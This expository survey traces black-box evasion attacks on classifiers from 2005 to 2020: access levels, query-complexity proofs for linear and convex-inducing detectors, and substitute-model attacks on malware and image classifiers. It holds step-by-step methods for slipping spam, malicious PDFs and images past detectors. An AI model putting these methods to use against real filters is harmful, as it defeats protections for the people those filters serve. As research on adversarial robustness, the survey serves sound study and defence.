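# Black-box evasion attacks on classifiers, 2012 to 2020: from convex-inducing models to label-only attacks on text

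## What a black-box evasion attack is and what the attacker can see

In a black-box evasion attack, an attacker who cannot see inside a trained classifier alters an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker sends the classifier chosen inputs, reads its answers, and adjusts the inputs in response. The input may be a photograph, an e-mail, a program file or a film review. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, separates evasion, which happens after training, from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Its history of evasion includes work on spam filters from 2004. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most of them have worked with images, where the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice.

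### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each colour pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A neural network first computes an unbounded number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), class i has logit Zᵢ and score Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ). The label is the class with the highest score.

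Take an invented classifier with three classes and a photograph of a dog whose logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0. An attacker alters the photograph in two steps:

| Input | dog | fox | cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | dog |
| half of the change | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | dog |
| whole change | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 | fox |

Each row shows one query, meaning one input sent to the classifier and the answer it returned. The perturbation is the difference between the original input and the altered one. Between the second and third rows, the photograph crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fox".

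Suppose the whole change raises one number in the image by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone. Its ℓ0 distance is 2, the count of numbers changed. Its ℓ1 distance is 0.07, the sum of the absolute changes, and its ℓ2 distance is 0.05, the Euclidean length. Its ℓ∞ distance is 0.04, the largest single change. An attacker can make large changes to a few pixels under a limit on ℓ0, or small changes to all of them under a limit on ℓ∞.

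Distances reported in different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same symbol. In their ℓ0 distance, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change, whereas an earlier attack they tested against counts each value separately. They concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". The four distances suit text poorly because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, instead use the share of words changed and a computed score for similarity of meaning.

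### The gradient attack that black-box methods imitate

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the classifier's error grows as each input number rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J), where J is the training loss for the correct label. Every number moves up or down by exactly ε, the most an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output then shifts by εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. With ε = 0.25, the method made a simple classifier of handwritten digits wrong on 99.9% of test images. Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower but looks for a small change. Its ℓ2 form minimizes ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ,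 −κ). Here t is the target class, c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the target, and κ sets the margin by which the target should lead. The loss f stays positive as long as any other class leads the target. With fox as the target and κ = 0, it falls from 1.0 to 0.4 to 0 over the three rows of the example.

Many black-box attacks use one of these methods but replace the gradient with an estimate. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which estimates gradients from scores, replaces each logit in the loss f with the logarithm of the corresponding score. The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log score is subtracted from another, and log Fᵢ − log Fₜ equals Zᵢ − Zₜ exactly. An attacker with precise scores for all classes can therefore calculate f without seeing the logits, but must still estimate its gradient.

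### Levels of access, from all scores to no queries

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) treats access to all class scores as the standard black-box setting. The attacker sees the whole row of the example table, but not the model's parameters, gradient or training data. The second query is already useful because it shows that the score for dog has fallen by 0.13 and the score for fox has risen by 0.12. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) expect this much feedback when a service has few classes, or when the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, according to *SoK*, their survey of attacks on image classifiers.

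An attacker may see only the true class's score. The local-search attack in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) uses that one probability, plus the names of the top-ranked classes to check whether it has succeeded. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.54, the attacker doesn't learn how the lost 0.13 was divided among the other classes. The true class's score is enough for an untargeted attack but gives poor guidance for a targeted one.

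Commercial services often return only the top few scores. Ilyas and colleagues describe Google Cloud Vision as giving scores for a varying number of top classes, and those scores did not add up to one. If the service returns only the top score, the example yields "dog, 0.67", then "dog, 0.54", and fox appears only once it has the highest score. A targeted attacker who starts from the original photograph therefore cannot see the target's score for most of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues instead start from a picture of the target class and blend in the original while keeping the target on the list. This level ranks only loosely below the previous one, because a list of top scores includes some rival classes, which the true class's score alone does not, but omits the true class once it drops out of the top few. Although this setting is common, Suya and colleagues found only one attack among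 164 that was explicitly designed for top scores.

A coarse verbal rating gives the attacker even less information. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) compared five commercial detectors of pornographic images. Four returned a probability or a numerical score, while Google's returned a word on a scale from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY, or UNKNOWN. With such a scale, the attacker can see when an input moves from one rating to the next, but not any movement within a rating.

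With the label alone, the three queries in the example return dog, dog and fox. The first two labels are the same, although the second input is much nearer to the boundary. At almost every input, a small enough change leaves the label the same, so there is no slope to measure. Label-only attacks therefore usually work in the opposite direction from score-based attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of attack implementations, describes score-based attacks as moving an input toward the boundary and label-only attacks as trying to make an existing perturbation invisible. Ilyas and colleagues count an ordered list of several labels as label-only access, although the order reveals some information about the scores. Others use the term for the single top label.

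Lastly, the attacker may be unable to query the target at all, which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must pass a victim's filter that its author cannot query. The attacker can then only craft inputs against another model and hope for transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. An attacker who trains a substitute model on the target's answers also relies on transfer, but uses queries to train the substitute.

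Ilyas and colleagues put numbers on three of these levels. They attacked one ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs) with randomly chosen target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05:

| Scores or labels available | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| all class scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| top class's score only | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

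They quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image filter. At that price, the first median query count would cost about $28 and the last about $6,500. The label-only figure comes from 100 images, the others from 1,000. More importantly, the table compares three algorithms from 2018, and part of the gap comes from the algorithms themselves, because extra information helps only if an algorithm uses it well. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a random search written for all class scores, to use only the top score. A label-only attack, which uses no scores, beat this adapted version over most of the range they tested.

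### The methods in order of date

Label-only attacks appeared early, so the access that papers assumed did not shrink steadily over time. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied linear classifiers, and Nelson and colleagues (2012) studied convex-inducing ones, which divide the space of inputs into two parts, one of them convex. Both papers assumed an attacker who sees only labels. Papernot and colleagues (2016) made the same assumption in the first black-box attack on deep networks, which trained a substitute model on the target's labels. NIST describes that attack's queries as score-based, but Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote in the same year that it needed the class label.

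Much of the later deep-learning work assumed that the attacker could see scores. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) notes that all the gradient-based and search-based attacks it reviews require complete prediction scores. In December 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, returned to label-only attacks with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final decision and works on large image networks. NIST calls it the first label-only method, but Brendel and colleagues cite the 2005 and 2012 papers as earlier label-only work and present their own as the first effective attack of this kind on complex models and natural images. Two later label-only attacks, OPT and HopSkipJump, search more efficiently.

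Attacks on text made a similar shift some years later. DeepWordBug, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues all use the classifier's scores to choose or judge their edits. In 2020, Maheshwary and colleagues used only labels. They name one relevant label-only predecessor, by Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), which needed training data as well as labels.

| Year | Method | What the attacker sees | Input | Measure of change |
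|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek | label | feature lists, as in spam filters | weighted ℓ1 |
| 2012 | Nelson and colleagues | label | feature lists | ℓp, chiefly ℓ1 |
| 2016 | Substitute model, Papernot and colleagues | label | images | set by the attack run on the substitute |
| 2016 | Random pixels, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | label | images | pixels changed (ℓ0) |
| 2016 | Local search, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | true class's score, top labels | images | pixels changed (ℓ0) |
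| 2017 | ZOO, Chen and colleagues | all class scores | images | ℓ2 |
| 2017 | Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues | label | images | ℓ2 |
| 2018 | Three attacks, Ilyas and colleagues | all scores; top scores; labels | images | ℓ∞ |
| 2018 | OPT | label | images | ℓ2 |
| 2018 | DeepWordBug | scores | text | character edits |
| 2018 | Genetic algorithm, Alzantot and colleagues | target class's score | text | share of words changed |
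| 2019 | Attacks on cloud detectors, Li and colleagues | scores; from Google, a verbal rating | images | ℓ0 and image quality |
| 2019 | HopSkipJump | label | images | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| 2019 | TextFooler | scores | text | words changed, similarity of meaning |
| 2019 | Square Attack | all class scores | images | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| 2020 | Genetic algorithm, Maheshwary and colleagues | label | text | words changed, similarity of meaning |

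### Success rate, size of change and number of queries

Researchers judge these attacks by how often they succeed, how much they change the input and how many queries they make. The success rate should cover only inputs that the classifier originally got right. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who can pick the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change the 20% of inputs it already misclassifies.

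Their own experiments show how a single figure can mislead. They compared several loss functions on handwritten digits, using the hardest target class for each image. One succeeded on 18% of images with an average ℓ2 change of 2.93, and another succeeded on all of them with an average of 6.03. Both averages cover only successes, and the first is lower because that attack failed on the images that needed larger changes.

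An attack can succeed just as easily when the size of the change is unlimited. The untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the classifier already mislabels, so its starting point counts as a success if misclassification is the only criterion. It uses all its later queries to bring the image closer to the original. Brendel and colleagues mention a simpler label-only attack, a straight-line search in a random direction, but its perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks.

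Attack rankings can also depend on whether a paper limits the change to the input and reports the success rate, or lets the attack run and reports the smallest change it found. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks on deep networks that estimate gradients do better at finding the smallest change, while gradient-free searches tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially in ℓ∞ distance.

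## Proofs of how many queries evasion needs, 2005 to 2012

The first theorems about label-only attacks concern two-class detectors, such as spam filters. An input is positive if the detector flags it and negative otherwise. The attacker starts with a positive input, such as a spam message, and wants a negative one that differs from it as little as possible. The worst-case number of queries depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on how the attacker measures the difference between inputs.

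### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

Lowd and Meek (2005) formulated the problem in *Adversarial Learning*. They considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Their attacker knows one positive and one negative example and can send the classifier any other input to learn its label. Each such request is called a membership query.

The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how much worse an altered input is than the one the attacker would ideally send. Lowd and Meek mostly use a weighted ℓ1 distance, a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|, where xᴬ is the ideal input and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A spammer, for example, would assign a high cost to removing the product's name. The attacker wants a negative input whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), which is the lowest cost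 of any negative input. Lowd and Meek count an attack as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two examples.

They proved that an efficient attack exists against any linear classifier with continuous features, which flags x when w·x > T for weights w and a threshold T. The attacker first turns the positive example into the negative one, one feature at a time. The label must flip along the way, and the feature that flips it has a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker then moves the feature by one unit to get a point at a known distance from the boundary. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips. The further a feature has to move, the smaller its weight,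 so these searches yield all the weights relative to that of the feature that first flipped the label.

Once the attacker knows the weights, changing one feature is enough. Suppose a message must lose 6 points of spam score. One feature is worth 3 points per unit and costs 2 per unit to change, while another is worth 2 points and costs 1. Using only the first costs 4, using only the second costs 3, and any mixture costs between 3 and 4. The best choice is the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. A final binary search along that feature finds a negative input whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the MAC, for any ε > 0.

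Real spam filters often use Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek showed that deciding whether a given Boolean feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so an attacker has little hope of efficiently learning even the signs of all the weights. Without knowing the signs, the attacker can still start from the negative example and repeatedly undo a change or replace two changes with one, as long as the label stays negative. When neither move works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally.

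No such guarantee holds for Boolean classifiers in general. For example, if a filter lets through exactly two messages, an attacker who knows one but would prefer the other can find it only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many messages.

Lowd and Meek also tested the Boolean attack in simulation. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and let the attacker change only words from a list. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With 1,000 randomly chosen words, the medians were 23,000 and 9,000. More than half the runs ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst ended 50% above it, within the theorem's limit of 100%. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never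 found a first word that flipped the label (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek chose their algorithm because it was easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker with knowledge of the domain to need far fewer queries.

### From linear to convex-inducing classifiers

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a much larger family of classifiers. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2012, so other papers often cite it as Nelson and colleagues (2012).

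A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A classifier is convex-inducing if its positive class or its negative class is convex. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing because both of their classes are convex. Other examples are anomaly detectors that accept whatever lies inside a sphere around normal data, some quadratic classifiers, and any classifier whose positive class is an intersection of half-spaces.

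Learning the boundary of an arbitrary convex set can take a number of queries exponential in D, the number of features, so Lowd and Meek's strategy of learning the classifier first would be impractical for this family. Nelson and colleagues observed that the attacker needs only one good point and doesn't have to learn most of the boundary. In the task they call near-optimal evasion, the attacker must find a negative point x with A(x) ≤ (1 + ε)·MAC, where A is the cost function. With ε = 0.1, the point's cost may exceed the minimum by at most 10%.

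Their algorithms keep two bounds on the MAC and narrow the gap between them. The upper bound C⁻ is the cost of the best negative point so far, which at the start is the attacker's negative example. The lower bound C⁺ is a cost up to which every point is positive. At each step the algorithm tests the geometric mean √(C⁺·C⁻), and the outcome replaces one of the two bounds. This halves the logarithm of the ratio C⁻/C⁺, so the number of steps needed is

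L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉.

Suppose a detector has D = 100 features, the initial bounds are 1 and 100, and ε = 0.1. Log₂ 100 is about 6.64 and log₂ 1.1 is about 0.1375, so their quotient is about 48.3 and L = 6. The ratio between the bounds falls from 100 to 10, then to 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and 1.07, which is below the required 1.1.

The hard part is testing a cost, because to raise the lower bound to C, the attacker must know that all of the infinitely many points with cost C or less are positive.

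### Multi-line search when the positive class is convex

With a weighted ℓ1 cost and a convex positive class, 2D queries are enough for such a test, where D is the number of features. The points that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped region, called an ℓ1 ball, around the attacker's original input xᴬ. This region has 2D corners, two for each feature. At each corner, only one feature d differs from xᴬ, and it is higher or lower by C/c_d, where c_d is the cost per unit of change in that feature.

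Any point x of cost C is a weighted average of these corners. The corner for feature d gets the weight c_d|x_d − x_dᴬ|/C, and these weights add up to 1. For example, in two dimensions with c₁ = c₂ = 1, a point that raises the first feature by 0.3C and the second by 0.7C lies on the segment between two corners, seven tenths of the way to the second. If all the corners are positive, convexity makes every such average positive. Points that cost less than C lie between xᴬ, which is also positive, and the surface of the ball, so they are positive too. The MAC is therefore at least C. If a corner is negative, it evades the detector at cost C, so the MAC is at most C.

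Multi-line search turns this into an algorithm:

1. Set the trial cost to C = √(C⁺·C⁻).
2. Query the corners of the ball of cost C one after another.
3. If all of them are positive, raise C⁺ to C.
4. If one is negative, stop querying at this cost, keep that corner as the best point so far and lower C⁻ to C. Drop every direction that has already given a positive answer at this cost.
5. Repeat until C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε.

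Step 4 drops directions safely because of convexity. If a corner is positive, so is the whole segment from xᴬ to that corner, and the search tests only lower costs from then on.

In the example, each of the six steps takes at most 200 queries, so the search needs at most 1,200. It uses all of them only if the classifier labels every corner positive at every step. Dropping directions can save many queries. If the 200th corner is the only negative one in the first step, the algorithm discards the other 199 directions and needs five more queries, for a total of 205.

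The search can start with less information than this. If the attacker has no lower bound, a preliminary search finds one in on the order of L + D queries, as long as xᴬ does not lie exactly on the boundary. If the attacker has no negative example, querying the corners at rapidly growing costs eventually finds one. If a feature must not change, the attacker leaves out its two corners. The guarantee fails if some features cost nothing to change, because a zero-cost evading point could then lie arbitrarily far away.

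### A faster variant and a lower bound

Multi-line search searches along its directions simultaneously, using a full round of queries each time it halves the gap. An attacker could instead finish the binary search along one direction before trying the next. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a shorter conference paper on the same work, points out that this alternative does best on the convex shapes where multi-line search does worst, and vice versa.

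K-step multi-line search combines the two. It picks one direction and takes K binary-search steps along it, which gives a candidate lower bound, and then queries all the other directions at that cost. If they are all positive, the algorithm has made K steps of progress for the price of one round. If one is negative, the candidate bound fails, but the algorithm can drop at least one direction for good. The first outcome can occur at most about L/K times and the second at most 2D − 1 times. With K = ⌈√L⌉, the total is at most

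L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1)·2D,

which is of order L + √L·D, compared with L·D for the plain search.

For L = 6 and D = 100, this bound is 1,406 queries, worse than the plain search's 1,200. The K-step search has the better guarantee only when L is larger. If the attacker wants to come within 1% of the minimum instead of 10%, L rises to 9. The plain search may then need 1,800 queries, while the K-step search needs at most 1,409. Because linear classifiers belong to the family, the K-step search also improves on Lowd and Meek's method, which takes on the order of L·D queries.

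Nelson and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can do much better. Any method that works for all convex positive classes must make at least D queries, and at least L, in the worst case. An example in 100 dimensions shows why it needs D. Suppose every query that costs less than 100 is answered "positive". After 99 queries, all the positive ones lie on a single hyperplane, and two detectors fit the answers equally well. One flags the full ball of cost 100. The other flags only the smallest convex set that contains the positive queries and the ball of cost 1. Away from the hyperplane, the second detector lets through points that cost barely more than 1. A near-optimal point therefore costs at most about 1.1 for the second detector but at least 100 for the first, so no point is near-optimal for both.

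The L queries are necessary because, whatever queries the attacker makes, some detector would give answers that each reduce the logarithm of the gap by at most half. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound of order L + D. In the example, the worst-case number of queries is between 100 and 1,200.

### Random walks when the negative class is convex

An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere has a convex negative class, so the attacker starts outside a convex set and looks for the lowest-cost point inside it. Querying the corners of the ball of cost C no longer works, because the ball can touch the negative class in the middle of a face while all its corners are still positive.

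For this case Nelson and colleagues used a randomized algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala (2004) that decides whether two convex sets overlap. Here the sets are the ball of cost C, which the attacker can describe exactly, and the negative class, which the attacker can explore only through queries. Starting from the known negative example, the algorithm takes a random walk inside the negative class. At each step it draws a line in a random direction through the current point and jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside the class, using queries to stay within it. After on the order of D³ steps, the walk's position is almost a uniform random sample from the class.

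The algorithm collects on the order of D samples. If any sample has cost C or less, the attacker has an evading point and a new upper bound. If none does, the algorithm averages half the samples to estimate the set's centre. It then cuts the set with a hyperplane through that centre, chosen so that the whole cost ball lies on one side, and discards the other side. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. If the algorithm has found no sample with cost C or less after on the order of D cuts, the two sets almost certainly do not overlap, and C becomes the new lower bound.

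The search makes about D cuts, with about D samples for each cut and D³ steps for each sample, so it needs D⁵ queries, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, D⁵ is 10 billion, far more than 1,200, although the actual number also depends on the omitted factors. The method assumes that the negative class contains a small ball, so that the set is not infinitely thin. The method can also fail, with small probability. An attacker who does not know which of the two classes is convex can run both searches, and the total number of queries is still polynomial.

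Badenbroek and de Klerk later approached a closely related problem differently in *Complexity Analysis of a Sampling-Based Interior Point Method for Convex Optimization*. Their method minimizes a linear function over a convex body, using only membership queries to explore it, and also relies on random sampling.

### Exponentially many queries for Euclidean distance

Most later attacks on images measure change by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance instead of ℓ1, which makes the problem much harder when the positive class is convex. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside an ℓ1 ball of radius C has a radius of only C/√D. In the example, if all 200 corners at distance 10 are positive, the attacker can conclude only that every point within a Euclidean distance of 1 is positive. Multi-line search along the axes can therefore only guarantee a point whose distance is within a factor slightly above √D = 10 of the minimum.

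The attacker could search along more directions. But Nelson and colleagues proved that for ℓ2 cost every algorithm needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1),

in the worst case. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, α is about 5.76 and the bound is about 2 × 10³⁷.

The proof again uses a detector that flags everything closer than C⁻. From each positive answer, the attacker learns about one direction and, by convexity, something about nearby directions. To be sure that no evading point is more than 10% closer than C⁻, the attacker must cover the whole sphere with caps around the queried directions, each reaching out about 25 degrees from its centre. If any direction is left uncovered, another convex detector gives the same answers but lets through a much closer point in that direction. Eight such caps cover a circle, but covering the sphere in 100 dimensions takes at least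 2 × 10³⁷.

The bound falls quickly as the attacker accepts a worse result. These are its values for 100 features:

| Guaranteed cost, as a multiple of the minimum | Least number of queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 1.5 | about 3 × 10¹² |
| 2 | about 1.3 million |
| 3 | about 320 |

An attacker may need far more queries than these lower bounds, because the theorem doesn't give an algorithm that achieves them. For any fixed multiple of the minimum, the bound grows exponentially with D, the number of features. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing a result within twice the minimum takes at least 10⁶² queries.

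Nelson and colleagues proved an exponential bound for ℓ∞ cost at every ε below 1, which comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ queries in the example. When the negative class is convex, however, the random-walk method works for both distances. The ℓp distance generalizes those used so far. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 or ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

| Cost | Convex positive class | Convex negative class |
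|---|---|---|
| ℓp with p below 1 | polynomial for every ε | hard in general |
| ℓ1 | order L + √L·D | order D⁵, with high probability |
| ℓ2 | exponential for every fixed ε | polynomial, with high probability |
| other ℓp with p above 1, and ℓ∞ | exponential for small ε | polynomial, with high probability |

The exponential bounds apply to algorithms that guarantee near-optimality for every detector with a convex positive class. With fewer queries, an attacker may still find a small change that evades a particular detector. In the proof's hard case, no evading point is closer than the negative example the attacker starts with, and the exponentially many queries are needed only to confirm this.

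The bounds also depend on the attacker knowing little about the detector's type. A linear classifier has a convex positive class too, but an attacker who knows that the detector is linear can use Lowd and Meek's method to learn its weights to high accuracy with polynomially many queries. The attacker can then calculate an evading point with nearly minimal ℓ2 cost. The proof works only if the family of possible detectors includes a different convex detector for every direction the attacker has not checked.

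The theory does not cover deep networks, because neither side of their decision boundaries has to be convex. Some later label-only attacks on these networks also search along rays from the original image, but without convexity, positive answers give no lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### The assumptions, and what later theory answered

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and may query any point in feature space. In practice, a spammer who wants to query a chosen point has to write an e-mail with exactly those features, and such an e-mail may not exist. For example, half the corners in multi-line search lower a feature, but a word count cannot fall below zero. The detector also has to be deterministic and must not change during the attack, so the theorems don't cover a filter that retrains on the queries it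 receives. The attacker also does not try to hide. All the queries in multi-line search radiate from the message the attacker wants to send, which Nelson and colleagues acknowledge makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. They ignored this because they wanted to analyse the strongest possible attack.

*Classifier Evasion*, a position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists ten open questions, including whether the gap between L + √L·D and L + D can be closed and how hard it is to evade a classifier that gives random answers. They also asked how much an attacker would gain from seeing more than the label, and answered this for linear classifiers. If the classifier returns the value of w·x − T, each query gives one linear equation in the D + 1 unknowns, so D + 1 queries reveal the classifier completely. With 100 features, that is 101 queries for an exact answer, while multi-line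 search using only labels may need 600 to come within 10%, even though it has to search only half the directions when the classifier is linear.

Experiments on prediction services later showed a similar gap. According to Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) recovered logistic regression models from D + 1 queries. Such a model returns 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), and an attacker who inverts this function gets a linear equation in w and β. When the service left out the scores, they could still extract several types of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The factor of 100 does not carry over directly to evasion, because they were trying to copy the model, which is more than evasion requires.

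*On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studied detectors built from several linear classifiers, and *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert) extended the analysis from two classes to many. Each class in a multi-class linear classifier occupies a convex region. An untargeted attacker therefore has to leave a convex set, which is the easy case for ℓ1 cost, and Xiao and colleagues proved that changing a single feature is again enough when all features have equal cost. A targeted attacker has to enter a convex set, and searching along the axes from the original input may miss the minimum-cost point. For this case they proposed an algorithm that repeats the axis searches from the best points found so far. They proved a bound on its running time and measured experimentally how close it comes to the minimum cost.

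Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, analyzed a random case instead of the worst case. Their attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training sample or any random choices made during training, so the decision boundary is random to the attacker. They ask how many queries the attacker needs to do about as well as the best white-box attack. The attacker must find small perturbations that make the classifier misclassify a large enough share of the input distribution, whereas near-optimal evasion alters one given input. Głuch and Urbanke proved a lower bound that grows with the entropy of the boundary, which measures how unpredictable it is. If training could have produced many very different boundaries, the attacker needs many queries to find out which one it did produce. They worked out guarantees for two classical learning algorithms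 on two synthetic tasks.

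## Experiments with substitute models and malware detectors, 2013 to 2017

Nelson and colleagues' guarantees do not cover neural networks, or support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin) with curved boundaries, because neither class has to be convex. From 2013, researchers studied evasion of these models by building attacks and counting the successes. Such experiments can show that an attack works on a particular model and set of inputs, but they cannot establish a worst-case number of queries, and a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe.

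### A substitute trained on 100 files

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) devised an attack that works on any classifier that computes a smooth function g(x) and flags x when g(x) is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient of g downhill while staying within a set distance of the original. The attacker tries to make g as low as possible, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch an input that only just evades detection.

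An attacker without the model cannot compute this gradient. In the limited-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects other samples from the same source, labels them by querying the target, and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient in place of the target's.

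Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained each detector on 500 files and each substitute on only 100. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector almost always evaded it after 5 to 10 additions to a file, and attackers with a substitute did nearly as well. The attack was at first much less effective against neural networks, but only because g was almost flat far from the boundary, which left no slope to follow. It made progress once the researchers added a term that rewards resemblance to legitimate samples.

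This term also helps because a substitute is unreliable far from its training data. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered a 3 so that it would be classified as a 7. The misclassified image hardly resembled a 7 without the term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it.

The attacker had an advantage in this experiment because its 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data. Results were similar when the substitute learned from the files' true labels instead of the target's answers, because the detectors classified almost every file correctly.

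### Transfer between neural networks

An attack through a substitute relies on transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured how often transfer happens between neural networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 changes that made it misclassify every test image, and tested the altered images on the other two.

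| Change to the test images | Error of networks trained on the other half |
|---|---|
| smallest change that fools the original network | 5.1–8.2% |
| random noise of about the same size | 2.2–2.6% |
| the same change, enlarged by about two thirds | 22–50% |
| random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images, so the smallest changes rarely transferred. The enlarged changes transferred far more often, so an attacker who relies on transfer may have to accept a more visible change. Transfer was much more common between the two networks trained on the same half of the data, where the enlarged changes caused errors on 96% to 98% of images.

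### Building a substitute from labels

Collecting enough labelled data to train a substitute can be expensive. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by having the target label inputs that the attacker had generated. Their attacker sees only the predicted label and starts with very few inputs. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set S₀, such as ten images of each digit.
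2. Choose a type of model that suits the input, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target for the label Õ(x) of each input x in the set.
4. Train the substitute F on the labelled inputs.
5. Generate a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.
6. After several rounds, craft adversarial examples against the substitute, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and send them to the target.

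Step 5 is called Jacobian-based augmentation. It turns the set S_ρ of round ρ into the next set by the formula

S_{ρ+1} = {x + λ·sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ.

The Jacobian J_F(x) is a table of derivatives in which each class has a row showing how fast the substitute's output for that class changes as each input number rises. The square brackets select the row for the label that the target returned, sgn keeps only the signs of its entries, and λ is the step size. For an invented three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) whose row is (0.7, −0.1, 0.02), the signs are +, − and +, so with λ = 0.1 the new image is (0.6, 0.1, 0.9). The attacker then queries the target for the new image's label.

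The method aims to query the target where the substitute's output changes quickly, because tracing the target's boundary there takes more examples. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new inputs instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

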